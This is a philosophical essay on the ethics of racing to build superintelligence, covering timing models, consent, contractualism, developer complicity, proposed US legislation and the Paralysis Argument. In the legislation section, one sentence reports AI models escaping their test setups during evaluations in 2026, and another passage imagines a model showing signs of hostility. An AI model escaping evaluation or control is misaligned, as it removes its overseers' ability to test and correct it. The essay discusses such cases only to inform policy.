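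To promise a woman alive today another 1,400 years, a developer has to assume that the world stays peaceful and well governed until about 3400, with no new danger that raises her risk of death. That is as much a forecast about the distant future as any claim a longtermist makes. A developer who thinks we are clueless about the next thousand years can't rely on it, and would have to appeal to gains we can foresee, such as cures that add a couple of decades.

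Even with those gains, launching superintelligence still looks better for the young woman than never building it. If success adds 20 years and the risk of extinction is 10 per cent, her life expectancy rises from 60 years to 0.9 × 80, or 72.

### Eight months or eleven years

Few people who want a pause want it to last forever, so Bostrom then asks when to launch. While researchers make the technology safer, people keep dying of other causes. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and research cuts it by a tenth each year, he calculates that the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50 per cent, the best delay is 9.4 years. If research makes no progress, waiting gains nothing, and an immediate launch is best in his model even at a risk of 95 per cent.

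Bostrom's appendix gives the formula behind these figures. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ is the annual death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful one, and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. On these assumptions, if research cut the risk by a tenth each year, someone who wanted only to maximise her expected years of life would accept about a 19 per cent chance that everybody dies. If research halved the risk every year, she would wait until the chance was about 3 per cent.

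In more elaborate versions, Bostrom supposes that safety research will speed up once researchers can study a system that is nearly ready to use. He sums up the resulting policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards the capability and then pause, perhaps for months or a few years, before deploying it fully.

Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, agrees that delay has drawbacks, and criticises campaigners who would delay to avoid even a 1 per cent risk without asking how fast the risk is falling. But he expects a well-coordinated world would wait at least several years. Against delay, he counts the roughly 60 million people out of eight billion (0.75 per cent) who die each year, and a 0.1 per cent annual chance of some other catastrophe that ends humanity's prospects. Delay is then worthwhile if each year cuts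 the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight we give to future generations. Carlsmith thinks this would be quite easy to achieve for some years, though perhaps not for decades.

Bostrom uses an annual death rate of 2.5 per cent, more than three times as high. Carlsmith suspects that this is too high but says he hasn't fully worked out why they differ. It is probably because Bostrom's model gives everyone the same risk of death at every age. For the average person to live another 40 years in that model, one person in 40 must die each year. But most people die old, so far fewer of those now alive will die in the next few years. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.78 per cent of the world's population.

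If we put 0.75 per cent into his formula in place of 2.5, the risk at which people should stop waiting falls from 19 to about 6 per cent. When the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay grows from eight months to about eleven years. The true delay would be somewhat shorter, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they grow older. But a developer who says everyone's self-interest favours haste would still have to show that waiting hardly makes the technology safer. That is a forecast about the next decade, and nobody can reliably measure how quickly safety research reduces the risk of extinction.

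No single launch date would suit everyone. Bostrom points out that people who are old, sick, poor or miserable have less to lose and should prefer an earlier launch. He adds that if policymakers give extra weight to those who are worst off, as many philosophers think they should, the best date for the whole world becomes earlier.

Bostrom rejects the view that a life is like a cup that is full after about seventy years, which would give the young a stronger claim to go on living. He argues that extra years may seem unattractive only when they come with illness and loneliness, and that superintelligence might remove both. This is a reasonable defence of the old man's interest in an early launch, but it doesn't give the young woman a reason to accept a date chosen for his benefit, so it doesn't show that she would consent.

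### Patients who can still answer

The comparison with surgery is also awkward for a developer, because in Bostrom's version the patient decides whether to have the operation. A surgeon who operated on an unwilling patient because the statistics favoured it would be guilty of assault, even if the operation gave the patient a long life. Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and calls this a sign of a "shockingly elitist mindset". That is harsh on a paper that recommends no policy, but he is right that the omission matters.

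An AI developer resembles a surgeon who can treat one patient only by operating on the whole ward. If the others refuse, a dying man who wants the operation may lose his last chance, which he never agreed to. This is hard on him, but the others don't kill him by refusing. He has no general right to have other people's lives risked for his benefit, just as someone with failing kidneys has no right to a stranger's kidney.

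People also care about more than how long they live. Häggström suggests asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 she would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects her to dismiss the question as absurd rather than answer 95 per cent, or even 1 per cent. He thinks it would be a particularly bad kind of paternalism to risk everyone's life on the grounds that people are confused about what they really want. Carlsmith doubts Bostrom's account of self-interest for a related reason. It implies that people should be obsessed with surviving until superintelligence arrives, but hardly anyone is, and it isn't clear that they are making a mistake by their own standards.

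Bostrom allows for people's concern for their families. An old man may want a later launch for his granddaughter's sake, but she may want an earlier one for his, and Bostrom thinks these preferences roughly cancel out. This covers only concern for people now alive. Many people also want humanity to continue after they die, which an ordinary death doesn't prevent but an AI catastrophe would.

We can take this wish into account without long-run forecasts. A woman can want humanity to outlive her without a view on whether the year 3000 will contain more happiness than misery. We can tell that extinction in 2035 would frustrate her wish, and a developer who wants to know whether she would agree to the gamble has to consider that wish.

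A deeper objection to hypothetical consent, which Wong traces to Ronald Dworkin, is that people who would agree to something haven't agreed to it. If the risk is justified because it serves values any rational person would hold, then those values justify the risk and consent adds nothing. Wong also doubts that people could settle on such values, because geoengineering could change the conditions of human life, and people have deep and reasonable disagreements about what a good life is. The same is true of a technology that might end ageing. Some people would welcome a lifespan of 1,400 years, while others, including many religious people, would not want it.

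Doctors sometimes rely on what a patient would have wanted when she is unconscious and they can't ask her. But most people can be asked whether they accept the risks of AI. If they say no, a developer can't overrule them on the grounds that a more rational person would have said yes.

Bostrom makes much weaker claims for his models than a developer might like. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* opens with a warning that it omits important factors that would affect which timeline is best overall. Bostrom has also told critics that the 97 per cent figure is only the risk at which life expectancy breaks even, not an acceptable level of risk, and that he doesn't endorse considering only existing people. He is wary of pauses largely for practical reasons. A ban could drive AI research underground, move it into military programmes or less cooperative states, or become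 permanent.

Häggström thinks these disclaimers let Bostrom publish an argument for rushing ahead and then disown it when challenged, and he fears that policymakers will take the argument literally. Whether or not he is right, a developer who uses Bostrom's figures has to accept the disclaimers too.

### Good odds and the people who lose

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that the probability of extinction in his models could instead stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. One reader saw a disturbing implication. Suppose a launch were certain to kill 97 per cent of people, chosen at random, and to give the rest a little over 1,400 years. Each person's life expectancy would be slightly higher than it is now. The same would be true of a launch with a 97 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 3 per cent chance of giving everyone those long lives. Almost anyone would call the first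 launch monstrous. If we care at all about humanity continuing, the second is worse, because it would probably leave nobody alive.

Bostrom replied that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. He added that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from allowing a technology to progress. Both replies seem fair, but they imply that good odds for each person aren't enough to justify an act.

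Contractualists, who ask whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that permits an act, disagree about how much good odds can justify. Ex ante contractualists look at each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Ex post contractualists look at what actually happens to the people who are harmed, and don't treat a person's death as a smaller burden because she was unlikely to be the one who died. Scanlon took something like the ex post view in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), but later moved towards the ex ante view.

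Johann Frick defends the ex ante view in "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015) with an example about vaccines. A virus will kill a million children unless we give them one of two vaccines. The first will save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. Most parents would probably choose the second for their own child, and Frick thinks we may choose it for all of them. But about a thousand children will then die, and each loses far more than a child would lose through a paralysed leg. An ex post contractualist therefore has to prefer the first vaccine. By similar reasoning, she may have to forbid air travel, since falling aircraft occasionally kill people on the ground so that others can travel conveniently.

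The ex ante view seems more plausible here, and it gives AI developers a possible defense. If launching superintelligence improves everyone's prospects, perhaps nobody can reasonably reject a principle that permits it. But each person's prospects must improve, and the developer must also consider waiting. A girl who would have better prospects if the launch came ten years later can reject a principle that allows it now. An old man who would probably die in those ten years can object to the delay. His complaint is strong, and to explain why hers should prevail, a contractualist probably has to add that the company would be killing her by launching now but only failing to save him by waiting.

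On the ex post view, the developer would have to justify the launch to people who die in the catastrophe. When the second vaccine fails a child, we can point to the other children it saved. Extinction would leave no survivors to point to, so the developer could only say that things might have gone better. But ex post contractualism doesn't clearly favour a pause. If superintelligence would in fact have gone well, someone who died of cancer during the pause lost as much as a victim of the catastrophe would have, and perhaps more.

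Frances Kamm's Ambulance case suggests that, even if we reject the ex post view, a person's good prospects don't always justify harming her. Suppose a town could save more lives if its ambulance never braked for a pedestrian when stopping would mean that several patients die. The residents don't know whether they will one day be in the ambulance or in front of it, but they are more likely to be in it, so the policy gives each of them a better chance of survival. One day the driver sees a woman in the road. Many of us think he must brake, just as Foot's driver must stop for the walker on the path. The policy gave the woman a better chance of survival beforehand, but that doesn't seem to entitle him to run her over now.

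Frick answers that people who carry out a plan in stages must be able to justify each stage, at the time, to everyone it affects. The second vaccine passes this test because the doctors don't know, when they give it, which children it won't protect. The ambulance policy fails because the driver can see whom he is about to kill.

A single launch of superintelligence would be more like the vaccine, since nobody would know beforehand that it would kill anyone. Ambulance therefore doesn't show that the launch must be wrong if it really does improve everyone's prospects. But companies build AI in stages and learn something at each one. A company that found clear signs that its newest model was hostile, and carried on because the whole programme had once offered everyone good odds, would be much like the driver who sees the woman and keeps going. If she had agreed to the policy knowing that she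 might be the one in the road, the driver could at least appeal to her consent. The company couldn't appeal to anyone's consent, because it never asked for it.

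## From a developer's duty to a right to stop development

AI developers often defend themselves by saying that somebody else will build superintelligence if they don't. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* (September 2026), the computer scientist complained that companies admit their products could cause a catastrophe, offer no convincing way to prevent it, and then excuse themselves by saying they are in a race. If this defence succeeds, a developer who joins the race does nothing wrong, so nobody can justify stopping that developer on the grounds that it is acting wrongly.

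### Selling weapons the dictator will buy anyway

In a case called Arms Trader, MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a brutal dictator who wants to buy weapons from an arms trader. She knows that he will use them to oppress and murder civilians, and that if she refuses, he will buy the same weapons from a less scrupulous competitor. Refusing won't make the civilians any safer, but it still seems clear that she should refuse. The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing explains why, since she takes an active part in the killings only if she sells the weapons.

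This explanation works only if people can do harm through the choices of others. Quinn suggested that the doctrine should not cover remote harms for which some other wrongdoer is more directly responsible. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that our reluctance to say that the trader killed anyone is a fact about language. Foot noticed that having someone killed is not strictly killing him but seems morally the same. We also say without hesitation that Stalin killed millions, although he acted through other people. If MacAskill and Mogensen are right, a company can't clear itself merely by showing that a terrorist misused its model.

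So being replaceable needn't excuse anyone. But the trader's sale doesn't change what happens to the civilians, while an AI company may claim that its participation makes disaster less likely. Suppose the trader could sell the dictator rifles that jam. Her sale would then save some civilians, and it is much less clear that she should refuse.

Suppose the chance of extinction is 20 per cent if a careful company stays out of the race and 18 per cent if it joins, because its safety research makes its rivals' models less dangerous. Of those 18 points, 12 come from the rivals and 6 from the company's own models. Everyone alive is slightly safer if the company joins. But by staying out, it runs a 20 per cent risk of failing to prevent everyone's death, and by joining, it runs a 12 per cent risk of that and a 6 per cent risk of killing everyone itself. If killing counts k times as much as failing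 to prevent a death, we have to compare 20 with 12 + 6k. Joining is worse whenever k is above 4/3, and most people who accept the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing think k is much higher. If k is 10, a company has to cut the danger from its rivals by ten points for every point it adds.

An ex ante contractualist might be more lenient, because joining improves each person's prospects. But the excuse still depends on the company's figures of 20 and 18 being right, and a company that wants to build has an obvious motive to conclude that the world is safer with it in the race. Each company is also partly predicting what others in the same position will do. If three companies race only because each expects the other two to, all three predictions come true, even though superintelligence would not have been coming without those expectations.

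### Stopping together and stopping alone

Carlsmith thinks companies should stop together, but not necessarily alone. He considers the objection that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each participant does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all would do better if nobody raced. Under some theories of rational choice, people in this situation should follow the policy they would want everyone who reasons like them to follow, which might mean that Anthropic should stop. Carlsmith answers that some racers apparently intend to keep racing whatever anyone else does. They don't reason as Anthropic does, so Anthropic can't expect them to stop if it does.

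This reply seems right about the companies most determined to race, but it is a weaker excuse for not coordinating with reluctant ones. If four out of five companies stopped together, the fifth could still slow down, because it would have fewer published results to copy and fewer competitors to fear.

Carlsmith thinks the excuse may one day no longer hold, and that Anthropic should then drop out on its own and turn to advocacy, or to safety research that it gives away. He wishes he were more confident that it would. He is also wary of defences of the company that rely on it doing good things at great cost to its business.

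One such defence is that a leading company has more influence over regulation. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, tests this against a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers, which Politico published in October. He argues that the draft is much weaker than a rival bill already before Congress, and that it would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. One draft isn't enough to judge what Anthropic's influence has achieved overall, but a company that builds dangerous technology in order to win strong rules loses much of its excuse if it asks for weak ones.

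Some critics of Anthropic refuse to weigh its good influence against the danger. They argue online that the rule against building a doomsday machine is as plain as the rule against murder, and that it still applies when other people break it. In their analogy, if several people are planning to murder Bob, you may not try to murder him yourself by a method that is slightly less likely to work. Defenders of plans like Anthropic's compare them to a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise die, which adds a new risk but lowers the total. The critics reply that a surgeon still needs the patient's consent.

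The defenders concede that a company would be reckless to continue if it could end the danger by stopping. They deny that any company can do this, and compare Anthropic to a country that keeps its nuclear weapons while its rivals have theirs, even though an accident could start a war. The comparison is too favorable to AI companies, because a country's missiles may deter its rivals from firing, while a company's new model is more likely to encourage its rivals to keep developing their own.

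The reason for believing in the rule also matters. Some of the critics defend strict rules because we can't foresee the remote effects of breaking them, and because people who keep them tend to make the world better. Anyone who thinks we are clueless about remote effects can't easily use this defense, since it relies on a general claim about what those effects will be. Preston-Roedder offers a better defense. Suppose imprisoning suspected violent criminals without trial would produce somewhat better results overall. Many of us would still think it wrong, so our reason to observe the constraint doesn't seem to depend mainly on its benefits. If a developer's duty not to build superintelligence is like this, it survives even if we can't predict what good it will do.

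### Whether the staff should leave

An engineer is even easier to replace than a company. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says many safety researchers feel trapped, because less conscientious people will take their places if they stop, and they risk taking part in enormous harm if they carry on. Benton left in late August 2026 to join METR.

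A month after Benton's essay, Yoshua Bengio (2026), in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, told safety-minded staff to leave. He grants that they have real reasons to stay, since they have far more information and resources than the public, and says he isn't judging them. But he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, and he rejects both the claim that America must beat China and each company's claim that only it will use the technology morally. He also admits that he minimised warnings about AI for years because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm.

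One objection is that if only the conscientious people leave, the companies will keep those who care least. This is a serious problem for a researcher who wants to lower the total danger, but less so if she can do equally good work elsewhere. Bengio offers her a place at LawZero, a non-profit he founded to try to build AI that is safe by design. He says Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to its work. He is therefore recruiting as well as advising, which is a reason to check his arguments but not to dismiss them.

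Someone concerned mainly with her own part in a wrong needs to ask what her work contributes. Carlsmith says that a new employee should expect, by default, to strengthen whatever her institution is already doing, so if it does harm on balance, she probably will too. He adds that her particular work may have the opposite effect, though he doesn't try to fully settle when such work is permissible.

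A clerk who stays in the arms trader's office to warn villages before each attack is not a party to the killings in the way the salesman is, though the same sales pay them both. An AI researcher who looks for signs of deception in models, and whose findings can stop a release, is like the clerk, while one who makes the next model more capable is like the salesman. Much safety work falls between the two, because making a model more obedient also makes it easier to sell. A safety researcher becomes more like the salesman if her employer uses her tests mainly to reassure customers and ignores bad results.

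### What outsiders may do

Even if developers are acting wrongly, it doesn't follow that anyone else has a reason to stop them, because a constraint applies only to each agent's own actions. Outsiders would have a reason if everyone had a duty to minimise wrongful risks, but they would then also have to endanger innocent people whenever doing so prevented someone else from endangering more. Anyone who rejects that implication needs another explanation of how the developer's duty gives outsiders a reason to intervene.

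If each of us owes it to others not to expose them to serious risks, as Bowen holds, then those others have a claim against us. They may defend themselves, and third parties may help them. This is why a bystander may snatch the revolver from a man who is playing Russian roulette on his sleeping housemate. The bystander is defending her because she can't defend herself, not trying to reduce the number of wrongs in the world, and he doesn't need to predict what she or her descendants will do if she lives.

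Ordinary morality permits force in defence of others only if the threat is wrongful, or at least one the victim doesn't have to put up with. The force must also be necessary, meaning that no gentler method would work as well, and the harm it does must be proportionate to the harm it prevents.

Proportionality is easy to satisfy if only the company suffers. A fine or a cancelled product is minor compared with removing a substantial chance that everyone dies. Proportionality is harder to satisfy when the harm falls on people who have done nothing wrong, such as patients waiting for a cure. These patients are more like the bystanders in Preston-Roedder's police chase, whom officers may endanger only in proportion to the good the officers expect to do.

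Necessity is more demanding. If inspections and better security would make a model safe enough, the defence of others can't justify a halt. It also can't justify force that achieves nothing. The arms trader can't excuse herself by saying that somebody else will sell the weapons, but if she is right, police who close only her business will save no civilians. Similarly, an AI developer has a poor excuse if it says that its rivals would carry on anyway, but this is a good objection to closing that company alone, because doing so might leave everyone in as much danger as before.

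These conditions also exclude private violence, even in defense of others. An attack on an AI company would injure people with little say over what the company builds and leave its competitors free to continue. It would also bypass legislatures that are already considering how to restrain the whole industry. Violence won't produce a law that binds every company, and someone terrified of superintelligence has a strong reason to want such a law.

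### Licences and the bills before Congress

A government has broader power than a bystander to restrain dangerous activities. It can require pilots and nuclear operators to hold licences without proving that any of them is about to hurt someone. A surgeon who operates after losing his licence breaks the law, however skilled he is. Dangerous activities need common rules because people often judge their own case badly, and those they endanger have no way to check. Public rules also partly answer the complaint about domination, since voters can at least remove officials.

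A law can also weaken the developer's excuse that if it stops alone, it may lose its business to a less careful competitor. A rule for the whole industry removes that worry within one country. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wants independent monitors inside AI companies and says legislation is needed to make all the companies comply. Benton adds that companies which agreed among themselves to hold back could now face antitrust charges, so they need legal protection as well as political will.

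Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime that would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would test the models. The bill would in effect give a legal basis to what the Trump administration already does.

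Two Democrats and one Republican in the House of Representatives published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and the bill was still a discussion draft on 4 December. According to the press release from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would include civil penalties and emergency authority to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Hashim and colleagues report that government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. The Commerce Secretary could block the release of an unacceptably dangerous model, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

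Congress had passed neither proposal by that date, but they show how the two grounds for intervention differ in practice. The emergency power in the SAFE AI Act resembles the bystander's right to grab the gun, since officials could use it only against a serious and immediate threat. MONITOR's approval requirement doesn't depend on an emergency, so it puts the burden of proof on developers, as Häggström and Klotz recommend. But approval before release comes late if the danger begins when a company first runs a model. The models that escaped from their test setups in the summer of 2026 escaped during evaluations, a problem that testing before internal use addresses more directly.

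The SAFE AI Act also comes closer to authorising a pause. The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, could require companies to keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency power would apply almost at once. If Hubinger's estimate of 10 per cent over a decade is right and the risk is spread evenly, the risk over those 18 months is about 1.5 percentage points, or 120 million expected deaths.

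Some campaigners care as much about who sets the limits on AI as about the limits themselves. In September, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) published a letter to Senate leaders in which it and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, asked for mandatory safety standards set by the government and not by AI companies. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports on a bill that would go much further, permanently banning superintelligence and creating a cabinet-level department to police the industry. The case against developers doesn't easily support a permanent ban, because it concerns what they may do with present knowledge. If researchers found a safe method and people agreed to its use, the complaint about being put at risk would disappear, though someone worried about domination might still object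 to the power the builders would hold.

American law can't bind a foreign developer, and an American regulator can't consent to a risk of extinction on behalf of a farmer in Malawi. But the regulator needs much less authority over the farmer to refuse a licence than to grant one. By approving a model that might kill him, the regulator takes part in endangering him, and on MacAskill and Mogensen's view it is still responsible even if the company directly created the risk. Refusing the licence doesn't endanger him in this way, although he may lose something if the model would have helped him.

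### Blocking a rescue

A company that fails to invent a cure for cancer only allows patients to die, but a government that forbids the company to invent one may be harming them. Suppose a man is drowning and a swimmer is about to reach him. A woman who stays on the beach allows him to drown, but if she holds the swimmer back, most of us would say she has killed him or done something close to it.

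Fiona Woollard's theory of doing and allowing, which MacAskill and Mogensen discuss, suggests a possible difference between the two cases. Roughly, removing something that protects a person from harm counts as doing harm if the protection belonged to that person. By this test, a government that took insulin from a diabetic's fridge would be doing harm. A cancer drug that nobody has invented doesn't yet belong to any patient, so a ban on research that might lead to it looks more like allowing harm. But the drowning man doesn't own the swimmer either, and holding the swimmer back still seems much worse than staying on the beach. A government that bans AI development is therefore open to the charge that it does harm.

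If the charge is right, the harm-benefit asymmetry used to condemn developers can also be used against the government. Suppose a year's pause lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point, preventing 80 million expected deaths, but delays treatments that would have saved five million people. Bostrom bases his case for haste on deaths from this kind of delay, and the pause would prevent 16 times as many. But a government that gives harms a thousand times the weight of benefits would have to reject the pause, because it would be harming five million people to protect others.

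We can avoid this result by changing Foot's Rescue. Suppose a warden sees the jeep heading for the walker and closes a gate across the path. The driver can't reach the beach, and the five people drown. The warden has blocked a rescue, but it is hard to believe he has wronged the five. They could ask the driver to save them only by means he was entitled to use, and driving over the walker wasn't one of them. If developers wrong everyone by building superintelligence now, a ban blocks a rescue that nobody had a right to attempt in this way.

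The warden's defence justifies closing only the dangerous route. If he closed every road to the beach for a month, he would also stop ambulances, and the danger to the walker wouldn't justify that. A ban on superintelligence should likewise leave researchers free to use safer software that designs drugs or reads scans. The defence also depends on how likely the jeep was to hit the walker. If the chance was only one in a million, the warden would be responsible for the five deaths. A government that bans AI development on weak evidence of danger similarly risks being responsible for deaths that AI could have prevented.

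The government also can't ignore the cures it delays just because it was never going to invent them itself. In MacAskill and Mogensen's case Medicine, you have the only vial of a drug. You can use it to save one person, or let someone else use it to save five people whom you can't reach. Clearly you should let the five be saved. But if our reasons to let others provide a benefit were much weaker than our reasons to provide it ourselves, you should keep the vial for the one. So a minister considering a pause has to take the delayed cures as seriously as if the state's own laboratories were about to produce them.

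Drug regulators face a small version of this problem. They keep unproven medicines off the market, and some patients die waiting for one that turns out to work. Many countries make an exception by letting dying patients try drugs that are still in trials. No regulator could make the same exception for superintelligence, because it endangers everyone at once.

Enforcing a ban abroad raises a different problem because it may endanger people who have nothing to do with AI. Suppose a government threatens to bomb foreign data centres, and the threat has a 2 per cent chance of starting a war that kills a billion people. Averaged over the world's population, each person then faces a 0.25 per cent risk of death, which nobody has asked them to accept and which is two and a half times the 0.1 per cent cut-off used earlier as an example. The government may answer that enforcement makes them safer overall,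 but it can't simply assert this if it rejected the same argument from the company in the race.

The government can add that it is resisting a wrong, whereas the company is joining one. That difference affects what the government may do to the developers, but it hardly justifies killing people who live near their data centres. The government also couldn't blame all the deaths on the other country's decision to retaliate, for the same reason that the arms trader can't blame everything on the dictator. The case for restraint therefore supports treaties, inspections and limits on chip exports much more readily than air strikes.

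### Refusing to build and campaigning for a pause

A retired teacher already complies with a duty not to build superintelligence, so that duty gives her no reason to campaign for a pause. Any reason she has to campaign must be a reason to protect people from a danger that others create, and its strength depends on whether a pause would protect them. The arms trader should refuse to sell whether or not her refusal saves lives, but hardly anyone has a reason to campaign for a law that will save nobody.

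Someone can accept either reason without accepting the other. Carlsmith believes that companies should support a coordinated halt but that Anthropic needn't shut down alone. Someone else might believe that every developer must stop at once, but oppose a national ban because it would give a more dangerous country the lead.

The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing gives less guidance to a government than to a company. Unless the government funds or licenses the work, it only allows others to endanger people, whether it lets its own companies continue or stops them and a foreign rival takes over. It therefore has to compare the two dangers. Suppose its own companies would build superintelligence with a 10 per cent risk of killing everyone. If the government bans the work, a foreign developer will, with probability r, build it instead with a 20 per cent risk. The ban makes people safer only if 0.2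 × r is less than 0.1, so r must be below one half.

The value of r depends on what rival governments and companies do in the next decade or two, so estimating it doesn't require a long-run forecast. Officials can look for evidence by tracking chip sales or asking whether the rival would accept inspections. But they may still disagree about r, and ignoring the distant future won't resolve the disagreement. Someone who can't tell whether r is 30 or 70 per cent has no clear reason to support a ban in one country, even if she is certain that building superintelligence is wrong.

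A treaty that included the likely rivals would lower r, so the case for a coordinated halt is stronger. She would still have to predict whether enough countries would sign it and keep to it. A small chance of success could justify the effort if failure would leave people no worse off, but a failed campaign might provoke a rush to build before a ban. Bengio doubts that governments will regulate in time, even though the companies are asking them to. Sharing his doubt would weaken a campaigner's reason to lobby for a law, but not an engineer's reason to stop building.

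## The Paralysis Argument: constraints and the remote harms of ordinary acts

An engineer who refuses to work on superintelligence because it might kill people doesn't have to think about the year 3000, but she will still affect it. When she cycles home after resigning, she shifts the traffic a little and so, like Greaves's helper at the kerb, changes which children other people conceive. Over the centuries, some people will die because she cycled home when she did, and others will escape death for the same reason.

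A consequentialist can let these deaths and rescues cancel, since she has no reason to expect more of one than of the other. This is harder for someone who believes in constraints, because she thinks that saving one stranger doesn't make up for killing another. MacAskill and Mogensen conclude that unforeseeable effects are a bigger problem for her than for the consequentialist. In their Paralysis Argument (circulated in 2019, published in 2021), they combine the usual constraints on doing harm with some facts about human reproduction to derive the conclusion that we should do as little as possible. They don't believe this conclusion. They offer the argument as a reductio, in which the absurd conclusion counts against the constraints.

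### A trip for milk

Suppose a woman drives to the supermarket for milk and briefly holds up other motorists. Her trip may not change any conceptions that day. MacAskill and Mogensen estimate that an act has probably changed a conception once it has disturbed a total of 700,000 days of people's lives. Their estimate seems too cautious, since they assume that people have one child each on average, and a 76-year life lasts only about 28,000 days. If the trip slightly alters the timing of one other person's whole lifetime, it should change about one conception on average.

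Most of the children who exist because of the trip will drive. American motorists have three or four accidents each over a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand kill somebody, so roughly one motorist in a hundred will have a fatal accident. Once the trip for milk has added a thousand motorists, we can expect about ten of them to have a fatal accident. The trip has also replaced about a thousand other motorists, who would have had about ten fatal accidents with different victims. So the woman causes some people to die young and saves others, and both numbers keep growing.

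### Why a rescue doesn't cancel a killing

MacAskill and Mogensen use a case called the Dice of Fortuna to show that such effects don't cancel for someone who accepts constraints. A sealed box holds a pair of enchanted dice, and you don't know how many sides they have. If you shake the box, you gain a dollar, but a roll below the average will save somebody's life and any other roll will kill somebody. Most people who accept constraints would leave the box alone. The odds aren't quite even, because a roll exactly equal to the average also kills, so two ordinary dice would kill 21 times in 36. But it seems just as wrong to toss a fair coin on the same terms.

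If you leave the box alone, the dice neither kill nor save anybody. But if the woman stays at home instead of driving, some people in later centuries will still die young and others will still escape death, though they won't be the same people. She therefore has to compare deaths she would cause with deaths she would allow, so here the argument relies on both the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing and the harm-benefit asymmetry.

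Suppose that, whatever she does, one unforeseeable event will follow, equally likely to be a death or a rescue. She causes the event if she drives and merely allows it if she stays at home. Let allowing a death count as −1 and allowing a rescue as +1. Under the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, causing a death is worse than allowing one, so let it count as −10. Under the harm-benefit asymmetry, causing a rescue counts for less than 10, so let it count as +1.

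| What she accepts | Driving | Staying at home |
|---|---|---|
| Both principles | ½(−10) + ½(1) = −4.5 | ½(−1) + ½(1) = 0 |
| Only the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing (bringing about a rescue counts as +10) | ½(−10) + ½(10) = 0 | ½(−1) + ½(1) = 0 |
| Only the harm-benefit asymmetry (allowing a death also counts as −10) | ½(−10) + ½(1) = −4.5 | ½(−10) + ½(1) = −4.5 |

She has a reason to stay at home only if she accepts both principles.

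MacAskill and Mogensen conclude that doing good counts for no more than allowing it, other things being equal, because they find the implications of the middle row unacceptable. That row might appeal to a deontologist who wants to go on driving, since doing good outranks allowing good by exactly as much as doing harm outranks allowing harm. But it implies that Foot's driver should run over the walker, since five rescues at 10 each outweigh one killing. It also implies that you should keep the vial in Medicine, since saving one person yourself would count as 10 and letting someone else save five would count as only 5.

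They then repeat the reasoning for every remote event that might follow from the trip, and each gives the woman another reason to let things happen instead of making them happen. Getting milk can't outweigh all these reasons. Saving a child's life can't either, because the child's descendants will affect far more people than the one she saved. She should therefore try, as far as possible, to merely allow the consequences of her behaviour. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* describes this as freezing on the spot until we die for lack of food. The closest practice in any real tradition is the Jain sallekhana, in which a person sits still and starves to avoid harming any living thing. Living in a sealed bunker would be more comfortable, but travelling there and stocking it could also have harmful remote effects.

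The argument adds up many small chances of doing harm by using Lazar's method of weighting each moral reason by its probability. In *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Tenenbaum thinks deontologists should reject this kind of model. Tenenbaum argues that an agent who can't know that a certain act is in her power has different actions open to her, so we can't treat her choice as a risk-weighted version of a choice made with certainty. On this view the woman is choosing to drive, not choosing a risk-weighted version of killing, and we have to ask directly whether driving is wrong. This would stop the argument before it adds up any chances. But a deontologist who doesn't weight reasons by probability still has to explain why it is worse to fire a revolver with one bullet in six chambers than one with one bullet in 100,000 chambers.

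### Effects too distant to count

Lenman suggested that a conscientious person should ordinarily ignore effects she can't foresee. On his view, we should live decently with the people around us rather than try, futilely, to improve the distant future. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that this depends on what "foresee" means. It can't mean "know for certain", or we could take any risk with other people's lives. If it means "consider likely enough", we need to say how likely.

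They test a fixed limit with a case called Button. Pressing a button will bring you a modest benefit but might kill one person. The probability is just below the limit, so you may ignore it. You then learn that pressing the button might instead kill a million people, with the same probability. Surely you should reconsider. A reader in the online discussion *Mogensen and MacAskill the paralysis argument* suggests applying constraints to the probability that you harm each particular person. This would excuse the trip for milk, since the chance that it kills any given person in 2300 is tiny. But each of the million people in Button also faces a risk below the limit, and that doesn't make it all right to press the button.

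Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, gives a simpler reason why Lenman's suggestion fails. The woman can't foresee who will die because of her trip, or when, but she can foresee that somebody will. Similarly, if you poured a chemical into a well, knowing only that it would turn poisonous one day, you couldn't excuse yourself by saying that you had no idea who would drink the water.

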